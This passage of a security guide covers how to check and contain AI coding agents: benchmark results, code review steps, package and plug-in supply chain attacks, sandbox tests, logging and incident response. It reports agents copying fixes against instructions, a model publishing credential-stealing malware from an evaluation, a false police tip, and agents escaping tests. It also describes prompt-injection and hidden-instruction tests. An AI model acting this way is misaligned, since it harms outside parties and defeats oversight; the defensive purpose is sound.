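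*Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) introduced a public ranking of commercial agents on SusVibes. Compagna works for Endor Labs, which sells security tools. In April he concluded that agents were getting much better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. Later results from Endor Labs point to a different trend. The table follows two agents as their models changed, and the last column divides the secure score by the working score.

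| Agent | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 81.0% | 8.4% | 10% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 20.1% | 23% |
| Claude Code | Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Claude Code | Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
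| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, Claude Code's working score rose by almost 36 points and its secure score by about 2. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, the working score rose by about 6 points and the secure score by more than 28. Security lagged far behind correctness until this spring. It has since improved faster, but more than half of the working code that Fable 5.1 and Astra wrote still failed the security tests.

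The scores are approximate. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 37.4%, while Compagna (2026), posted the same day, gives 36.9%. Scores also depend on the harness. In one round of tests, Endor Labs found that GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 87.2% of tasks in Cursor, another coding agent, but for only 61.5% in Codex.

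In the April tests, SWE-agent running Opus 4.6 took the fix from the project's history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to look there. Endor Labs now discards such solutions, along with those a model remembers from its training. It removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions for these reasons, according to its *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. These removals probably explain the model's lower working score, and make its 57% hard to compare with the other rows.

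Veracode, which also sells code scanning, publishes a broader test. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that the share of generated code with a flaw fell from 44% to 38% and that the best models passed 73% of the tests. Most of the improvement came from one type of flaw.

The figures from DryRun, BaxBench and SusVibes have different denominators, so they shouldn't be averaged. They all come from tasks where a security mistake was likely or from whole applications with logins and stored data. For that kind of work, a team should expect a large minority of an agent's working code, and perhaps more than half, to contain a security flaw.

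### Which flaws keep coming back

The most common problem in DryRun's study was a missing access check. All three agents left some sensitive or destructive operations open to unauthorized users in both applications. An application that requires a login still has this flaw if a customer can open another customer's record by changing a number in the web address.

Agents also failed to apply protections they had written. Every codebase contained code to limit how often someone could send requests, which slows down password guessing, but no agent used it. In the racing game, all three agents correctly wrote code to check who was making an ordinary request, but none applied it to the separate connection that carried live game data.

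The game's server also accepted scores and account balances from the player's browser without checking them, so a player could send any number. The agents wrote a default secret for signing login tokens into the code. If nobody configures a different one, anyone who reads the default can forge a token and log in as another player.

Many scanners search for patterns, such as calls to functions known to be dangerous. These scanners have nothing to match when an access check is missing, and a protection that was written but never connected looks correct in its own file. Finding either flaw requires tracing a request through the application to see which protections it reaches.

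Telling the agent about security in advance helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 which type of flaw each task involved, its secure score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and its working score fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely flaws itself, its secure score was 14.5%, but its working score dropped to 50.0%. Some code that had been secure and working no longer worked, possibly because the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. Newer models may handle such advice better, but a team should still check the code.

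### Six checks, in order

The checks below start with the quick automatic ones, so that people don't spend time on changes that a machine could have rejected.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret scan | Keys and passwords in a recognisable format | Passwords that look like ordinary words; customer records |
| 2. Static analysis, which examines code without running it | Known dangerous constructions | Protections that nobody wrote or connected |
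| 3. Tests that try forbidden actions | Missing protections on the routes they try | Routes and actions that nobody thought of |
| 4. A separate reviewing model | Mistakes in logic that span several files | Flaws that the reviewer and the author both overlook |
| 5. Human review of sensitive files | Changes that break a business rule | Flaws in files that nobody marked as sensitive |
| 6. Protected merging | Changes that skipped a check | Whatever the other checks missed |

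Suppose the refund agent worked in a loosely controlled set-up, and its pull request corrects the calculation but has several problems. A test file contains the test database's password, copied from an old settings file. To make the fix easier to test, the agent has added a web address that returns refund details for any customer number it receives. The code behind that address pastes the number straight into a database query. The pull request also adds a new package.

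The secret scan should run on the developer's machine before the change is uploaded. A repository keeps its history, so a password deleted later can still be read in an older version, and the company has to replace it. The scan will probably find a password that sits beside a label such as "password" or has an unusual format, but it won't recognise customer names in a test file.

Static analysis should flag the customer number pasted into the query, because inserted text can change what the query does. The agent can fix this by sending the number to the database separately from the query. Even after that fix, anyone who finds the new address can still get every customer's refunds.

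A test for forbidden actions would catch that. It logs in as one customer, requests another customer's refunds, and fails unless the service refuses. Similar tests can make the request without logging in, ask for a refund larger than the original payment, or send the same request twice. These tests use the running application, so a protection that exists only in an unused file won't make them pass.

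Someone other than the agent that wrote the code should decide what these tests must prove. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the tests, since an agent that copies answers from a project's history against instructions may weaken a test its code fails. The tests should run in a sandbox, like the agent's own scripts.

The reviewing model should start without the first agent's conversation and get the whole project, not only the changed lines. Narrow questions work better than a general request for problems. For example, asking "Which addresses return customer data without checking who owns it?" should lead the reviewer to the new address, and asking where else the service calculates refunds might reveal a monthly report that still uses the old formula.

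DryRun reports that its own tool, which analyses code in context, found 88% of the flaws the company had planted in four test applications. Buyers should want to see that result reproduced on real code. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that models may be less reliable reviewers than that figure implies. Sonnet 4 had to predict which types of weakness each task involved. It named about seven per task, although a typical task had only one, and still missed roughly a third or more of the relevant types. Predicting flaws before writing code is probably harder than finding them in finished code, but a team should still expect both misses and false alarms. A model reviewer also reads the project's comments and documents, where an outsider may have planted instructions, so its approval alone should never be enough to merge a change.

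Reviewers' time is the scarcest resource. Haynes estimates that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure solutions for about $10 each, but that reading all the solutions from one run would have cost about $7,800 in reviewers' time. Cheaper code doesn't reduce the cost of review, because nobody can tell which solutions are secure without reading them all. A company can limit that cost by assigning reviewers to the files where mistakes matter most, such as those for logins, permissions, payments, build settings and the list of packages. In the refund example, someone who knows the refund rules should check the calculation against a few real cases, and someone should ask why the fix needs a new package.

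Reviewers notice changed lines more easily than missing ones, so even a careful reviewer can overlook a missing access check. Reviewing the plan first can help. In DryRun's racing game, most of the serious flaws found in the final scans came from design choices in the pull request that added player logins and saved games. An hour spent on that design might have prevented more harm than a long review afterwards.

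With protected merging, the code-hosting site blocks a change from the main branch until every required check has passed and the right person has approved it. The agent can propose changes but can't apply them on its own, provided that any later edit cancels the approval and the agent can't change the rules or the files that define the checks. The site can then enforce that the tests ran, but not that they were good tests.

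A team should also scan the whole codebase from time to time. DryRun recommends doing this as well as scanning each pull request, because the two find different problems. For example, one pull request may add an access check and a later one may add an address that should use the check but doesn't, and neither change would look wrong on its own.

### Package names that a model invented

The refund agent's new package needs a separate check, since it contains far more code than the agent wrote. It also might not be the package the agent meant. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist but have plausible names. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker publishes hostile code under one of these names on a public registry, a site from which anyone can download packages.

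In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names. When the researchers repeated requests that had led to an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker can therefore ask a popular model common questions, collect the names it invents repeatedly, and register packages under those names.

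The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are a poor guide to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Agents have also changed what happens when a model invents a package name. A chatbot could only suggest the package, whereas an agent tries to install it and gets an error if the name doesn't exist. The agent then looks for another package, so many invented names now do no harm. But if an attacker has registered the name, there is no error, and the agent may run the attacker's code seconds later.

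*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July. During a cyber security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions for a fictional system that named a nonexistent Python package. The model was supposed to be isolated but could reach the real internet. It created an account on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and published a package under that name with code to steal credentials. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, gave the model access to more systems. The model had reasoned that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it believed it was still in a simulation.

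A package can be malicious even when its name is correct. Trent also describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over an active session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package, which stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a self-copying program that spread through about 100 internal repositories and poisoned one of the company's own packages.

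Attackers can also compromise a well-known package at its source. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that someone used a stolen publishing credential to release several versions of the Jscrambler package that searched developers' machines for secrets. In November, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that two releases of Microsoft's official Python framework for building agents contained a program that steals credentials.

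### Plug-ins and skills

Coding agents can also install plug-ins, which add tools or commands, and skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work. Both normally run with the agent's access. A skill is harder to check than an ordinary package because part of it is prose. A sentence that leads the agent to upload a key file is as dangerous as a script that does so, but a scanner that looks for hostile code may ignore the sentence.

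Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous differ widely because they measure different things. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, a category that included hidden instructions and exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or roughly 0.16%, and one attacker had made more than half of those. Careless skills are therefore much more common than hostile ones, though a company would want to keep both off a machine that holds its credentials.

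Popularity and a clean scan are weak evidence that a skill is safe. The security company AIR published a test skill that linked to an outside page, so AIR could change what the skill did without touching the files that scanners had approved. AIR claims that the skill reached more than 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* could not confirm that number or the claim that AIR could have taken full control of every agent, but it judged the method sound.

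A publisher's name can also be misleading. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that researchers found 23 plug-ins published under official-looking names without permission, in a registry of more than 1,500. They found no malicious code in these plug-ins, but anyone could have used the same method to distribute malware.

### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces try to limit these risks by pinning. A reviewer approves one version of a plug-in, and the marketplace records that version's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Agents should then install only that version, even if the plug-in's owner changes the code or an attacker takes over the owner's repository.

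On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that the four most widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested the pinned version of a plug-in but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the approved version. That code then ran on the user's machine with the agent's access.

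Users did not have to click anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so the swap could reach people who had installed a harmless version months earlier. AIR built working attacks against all four agents. It also reports that attackers could take over the repositories behind plug-ins and skills in practice, after finding 925 skills in use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers.

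According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent needs one more line of code to compare the installed version with the pinned one and stop if they differ. Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. At the time of disclosure, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. Google advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

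AIR argues that a marketplace can't solve the problem, because the failure happens inside the agent. It sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, but its main advice, to update the agent, doesn't require buying either. A company still using an unrepaired agent should remove the agent's plug-ins or stop using the agent. A company that relies on pinning should test it by giving the installer a file that doesn't match the pinned fingerprint and checking that the installation fails.

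### Controlling what the agent can bring in

Three controls cover most of these cases, and the company's package server is the natural place to enforce them.

An approved registry, a package server that offers only packages the company has accepted, also protects against package names that an agent invents. Requests for those names return an error even if an attacker has registered them publicly. The registry needs protection too, because in the September intrusion the worm poisoned a package that the company itself published.

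Version locking protects against later changes to an accepted package. Most package tools can write a lock file, which lists the exact version and a fingerprint of every package, including those that other packages need. The installer should compare every download with its fingerprint and stop if one doesn't match. The company in the refund example should run its build in the mode that refuses to alter the lock file. Otherwise the installer may update the file without warning and use versions nobody reviewed. Locking would have kept existing users of Jscrambler on their old version until they chose to update, but it doesn't help a project that first adopts the package on the day of the attack.

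The registry can reduce the risk from new releases by refusing any version less than, say, seven days old, since security companies and registries often find malicious releases within hours or days. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was gone after about an hour. Malicious releases would still be found if every company waited, because security companies' scanners fetch new packages soon after they appear. Those scanners should run in a sandbox without useful credentials, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

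The delay becomes dangerous when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. In the same November review, Help Net Security described a Google finding that at least one group of attackers uses an AI agent to turn newly published fixes into working attacks without human help. A company therefore needs a way to adopt an urgent fix as soon as a person confirms that the release is the official one. An agent shouldn't be able to grant that exception, since an attacker could file a bug report claiming that an update is urgent.

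The same rules suit plug-ins and skills, with automatic updates turned off until the company knows that the agent verifies what it installs. Skills that fetch instructions from an outside page need particular care, because the page can change even when the skill is locked.

In the refund example, the new package may be unnecessary. If it only rounds amounts to the nearest cent, the developer can ask the agent to do that with the tools the project already has. Otherwise, the package server checks its name and the age of the release, the lock file records its fingerprint, and a person approves the addition with the rest of the pull request.

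### What the rules require of software makers

Under NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, software makers should protect code from tampering, review and test it for vulnerabilities, check the outside components they use, and repair flaws found after release. These practices apply whoever or whatever wrote the code. Version 1.1 dates from February 2022, and NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The framework is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It describes results and leaves the method to the company, which can use models for much of the reviewing but should be able to show that the reviewing works.

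The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, binds makers of hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when makers will have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of the components inside, take care when choosing third-party components, and provide security updates throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

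The Act places these duties on the manufacturer, so a company can't pass them to an AI model or its supplier. The duty to list components will be hard to meet if agents add packages that nobody records, but a lock file largely solves that problem. The billing service in the refund example is probably outside the Act, because the company runs it for its own customers and doesn't sell it as a product. A company that sold the same software to other businesses in the EU would be covered, and would have to keep repairing the agent's refund calculation for as long as it supported the product.

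## Testing the controls, keeping records and responding to incidents

The refund agent's limits depend on settings in the sandbox, the test database, the credential proxy and the code-hosting site. A mistake in one of these settings can go unnoticed for months, because the agent's ordinary work may never include an action that the limit should block. A team can find such mistakes by trying to cross each limit, using actions that would do no harm if they succeeded.

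### Five tests

The tests should run through the harness, under the agent's own identity and in the sandbox that real tasks use, because running the same commands in an administrator's ordinary terminal shows only what the administrator can do.

| Test | What to try | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fake credential | Leave a fake key in the developer's home folder and have a script search for keys | The script can't open the file | The script prints the key, or somebody tries to use it |
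| Forbidden destination | Contact a test server that the company owns but has left off the permitted list, then look up a made-up name under its domain | The sandbox refuses both attempts and logs them | The test server or the domain's name server records an attempt |
| Expired token | Read the refunds table with a token whose ten minutes have passed | The database refuses and logs the refusal | The database returns rows |
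| Write outside the workspace | Add a harmless comment to the shell's start-up file | The real file, viewed from outside the sandbox, is unchanged | The comment appears in the file |
| Hidden instruction | Add a sentence to a test issue that tells the agent to send the word "pineapple" to the test server | Nothing arrives, even if the agent tries | The word arrives |

A refused request is weak evidence that a control works if the request would have failed anyway, for example because the test server was offline or the token had never worked. The team should check that the server answers an ordinary machine and that the token works when first issued. The team can also revoke a newly issued token and time how long the database keeps accepting it, which is useful to know during an incident.

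A canary is a planted fake credential. It grants no access, but any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Someone should set off the alarm on purpose to check that it reaches a person. The canary can then stay in place, because any later alarm would mean that something had read a file it should not have been able to open.

The hidden instruction tests the model, but it tests the network boundary only if the agent obeys, so the team should also have a script send the word directly. Seeing the agent ignore the instruction a few times is also weak evidence that the model resists such attacks. An agent that obeyed them 14% of the time would still ignore 20 in a row about 5% of the time. OpenAI advises testers to follow the path to the affected system and confirm that the boundary limits the outcome there.

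OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different execution environment. A new model should trigger one too, even if nothing else has changed, because it may find a gap that the old model never tried. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. (NSA is the US National Security Agency, and CISA is the US government's civilian cyber security agency.)

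When the team expands an agent's access, it should also test the new limit. If the agent gains permission to write to one table, for example, a test should try to write to another. Ordinary scripts can run every test except the hidden-instruction test at almost no cost, so the team can run them every night and after each update to the harness.

### What to record for every run

A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and who allowed it. The entries below are for the script that looked for the refund fault.

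| What to record | Entry in the refund example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The developer's identity and the time of the request |
| Which agent and task | The refund agent, the task number, and the versions of the model and harness |
| The code executed | A copy of the script as it ran |
| The decision that allowed it | The rule that permits scripts with read-only database access, and the version of the policy |
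| The destination | The refunds table in the test database |
| The effect | 40 rows read, none changed |

The harness should copy the script when it runs, because the agent may rewrite the file a minute later, and the command that started it contains almost no information about what the script did. Asking the agent to repeat the task won't recover the script either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a workshop report NIST published in November, notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

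The harness should also record refusals. If an agent tried and failed six times to reach the live database, the team needs to find out why.

Version numbers matter most when somebody challenges a decision long afterwards. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months before a newer model replaced it. Two years later, a customer's lawyer asks why it turned her down. A saved copy of the agent's final settings may not explain the refusal, because the agent may have had a different prompt and policy at the time.

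Logs can also become a second store of private data. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of each decision, and to minimise or redact sensitive content. In the refund example, the log should record the number of rows the script read but not the customers' names. Scripts need the same care, since an agent may paste a customer's details into its code.

### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

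An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, whether a stranger told it to or it was tidying up. Claude Code, for example, stores its session file on the user's computer, where an agent with the user's access could change or delete it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to deny agents write access to logs and to hold any request to delete records until a person approves it.

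The harness should therefore run outside the sandbox and send a record of each action to a separate system as it happens, using a credential that can add records but can't change or delete them. If that system stops receiving records, the agent should stop too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitoring outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

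Even an accurate harness log records only what the agent asked for, while the database's log records what the database did. Suppose the agent reports that its script only read the refunds table, and the harness log shows only that the script ran. If the database's log shows three rows changed under the agent's identity, then they changed, despite the agent's report. The database's log is better evidence because the agent had no part in writing it, whereas a model generated the report, perhaps after reading a stranger's instructions.

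The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows why the receiving system's log is useful. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that after Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found it in the website's records and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. Anthropic could say what its model had submitted, but only the police could establish what happened to the tip afterwards.

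The receiving system's log doesn't show why the agent acted, and it identifies the agent only if the agent has its own identity. An investigator therefore needs the agent's log too, with a shared task number and synchronised clocks. A discrepancy between the two logs should raise an alarm. When an agent acts on another organisation's website, the company running the agent can't see the receiving log, and the best substitute is the record from the company's own network gateway.

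Some companies use a model to summarise their logs. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that CISA's August guide to logging treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events. Companies need to keep the original entries, partly because the model may be summarising text that an attacker wrote.

### How long to keep the records

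Records are useful only if they still exist when somebody discovers the problem. In 2026, discovery often took months.

The best documented delay followed a false tip that an Anthropic AI model submitted about an unsolved Philadelphia murder. According to the Philadelphia police statement, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police were notified on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

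*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article, reports two other delays. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, apparently the one affecting the government's Medicare portal, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The article doesn't give the dates behind the 84 days, so that figure is less certain than the dates from Philadelphia.

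The table shows what logs of different lengths would have held on the day of discovery or notice, counting four months as 120 days.

| Event | Delay | 30-day log | 90-day log | 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finds the false tip | 72 days | Gone for 42 days | 18 days left | 108 days left |
| The police learn of the tip | 81 days | Gone for 51 days | 9 days left | 99 days left |
| OpenAI notifies Australia | 84 days, as reported | Gone for 54 days | 6 days left | 96 days left |
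| Google confirms the Gemini breach | About 120 days | Gone for about 90 days | Gone for about 30 days | About 60 days left |

A 30-day log would have deleted its entry for the false tip on 17 August. The police would then have had no record of their own showing whether the tip had reached investigators, and would have had to rely on Anthropic's account. If Anthropic had also kept its records for only 30 days, it might never have found the tip.

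A 90-day log, which TechRadar calls typical, would have left the police nine days to learn what had happened, find the entry and save it. A company can estimate the retention it needs with a simple sum:

retention = days to detect + days to notify + days to investigate

With an assumed 30 days to investigate, this gives 72 + 9 + 30 = 111 days for the police and about 150 for the Gemini case. These figures are probably too low as a guide, because they come from incidents that somebody eventually found.

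Help Net Security reports that CISA's baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs. That would have covered all four rows, and it is a sensible starting point for agents with access to anything important.

In 2021 the US government told its agencies to keep far more log data. The memo that replaced that order in May concluded that keeping vast quantities of data without clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026).

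Records of decisions take up little space. If 50 developers' agents together run 10,000 commands a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, the records add up to 20 megabytes a day, or 7.3 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The full output of every command could take thousands of times more space, so a company can keep the output for a few weeks and the records for a year. When it learns of an incident, it should suspend deletion of everything related to it.

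### Responding to an incident

Suppose the canary's alarm goes off while the refund agent is working. The response should run roughly in this order:

1. Stop the agent's work, and pause other agents with the same set-up.
2. Revoke every credential that the agent held or could have read.
3. Save the evidence before anyone rebuilds the sandbox.
4. Look for anything the agent left behind.
5. Tell the people whose systems or data it affected.
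6. Repair the damage, fix the gap and test the controls before restarting.

Stopping a task and revoking its credentials are separate steps, and the responder has to do both, within minutes of each other if possible. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If the refund agent's script has copied a key to a stranger's server, the stranger can still use the key after the script is killed. If the company cancels the key instead, a script that has already read the refunds table can still send the rows out.

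Revoking access can take several steps. Buildkite, a service that runs companies' build jobs, added two emergency controls that administrators can use during a suspected incident. The table draws on Buildkite's *Require SSO sign-in again for your organization* and *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*. "Agent tokens" here belong to the programs that run build jobs, which need not involve AI.

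| Emergency control | What it ends | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Require everyone to sign in again | Sessions through the company's sign-in system | API tokens, agent tokens, OAuth tokens |
| Revoke OAuth access | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Personal API tokens, agent tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token |

An administrator who used both controls would still have left the personal API tokens and agent tokens working. These are the long-lived secrets a script is most likely to find in a settings file.

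Companies often hesitate to revoke a key because they don't know what else depends on it. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports the security company GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that companies list every machine identity before an incident and work out what they can isolate without breaking their live systems. If the refund agent shares its token with two other programs, the company should find that out and give each program its own token in advance.

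Deleting a temporary sandbox also deletes evidence such as the script and any files it left there, so the responder should first cut off the sandbox's network access at the gateway and copy its contents. The harness can cut off access automatically when a canary's alarm goes off. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous cases to human judgement.

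The search for anything the agent left behind has to go beyond the machine where it ran. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. The agent may have added a key to an account, scheduled a job, published a package or written notes that another agent will read.

A recent attack on the software supplier ConnectWise shows how such changes outlast a shutdown. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* reports that an attacker took over the identities that a ConnectWise backup product used to connect to its customers' systems, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of those systems. Most of these attempts may have failed, since the figure doesn't count confirmed breaches. ConnectWise disabled the connections, but Microsoft found that someone had added credentials and changed permissions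 in some customers' systems. ConnectWise couldn't check every customer's system, so customers had to check their own.

Before restarting the agent, the team should rebuild its environment from a version known to be clean and run the five tests again. It should also replay the recorded commands from the incident to check that the repaired controls block or detect them. Giving the agent the same prompt is a weaker test, because the agent might behave differently the second time and make an open gap look closed. Drills make recovery faster, and OpenAI suggests practising with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy.

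### The October 2026 practices and their critics

On 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the US government's most detailed cyber security guidance on the sandboxes used in AI model tests. Over the preceding summer, several developers had reported that their models had got out of test environments.

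The practices cover what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The table below also draws on *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, National Law Review's legal summary of all ten practices.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff | Single-use machines, short lists of permitted addresses, drills, outside auditors |
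| Detect | Monitoring; checks on the monitors | Canaries, logs that agents can't alter, deliberate attempts to fool the monitors |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Keeping rejected actions as well as completed ones, pausing similar agents, revoking credentials |
| Recover | Verified containment before a restart | Rebuilding from clean versions, replaying the incident |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Sharing timelines and transcripts with the organisations affected |

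The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that they "may also apply" to companies that use such agents. Most of the advice suits the company in the refund example, although few companies have reason to preserve a model's internal weights. National Law Review's lawyers expect the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give companies that use agents a reason to follow them now.

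The TechRadar article argues that the document neglects the organisations that agents harm. Its author is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of the company Mitiga. The author writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. After adding other documented cases, the author puts the total at probably more than 80. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's main audience.

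This criticism is partly fair. The agencies tell developers to accept reports from outsiders, notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised, and share evidence with them, but they don't tell those organisations how to prepare. TechRadar advises these organisations to require prompt notice in contracts with agent suppliers, publish a contact that developers can find, and keep logs long enough to check what a developer says.

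The author's point about identity logs is stronger, because the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the machine and the network but leave out the systems that issue and check credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the document refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens, but a reader who followed only the monitoring list could miss an agent that used a valid token to do the wrong thing. A company that uses someone else's hosted agent may have no access to the harness or the machine, so its own identity and database logs may be the only evidence it controls.

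The author also objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies count those actions as instructed by an attacker. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to learn whether its model misbehaves by itself. It is less useful to the refund team, which won't know at first whether a hostile issue or the agent's own mistake set off the alarm. The team should respond to both in the same way and use the records to determine the cause afterwards.

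MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide. One part would cover cyber security incidents involving AI, and another may cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and may revise its advice on managing logs.
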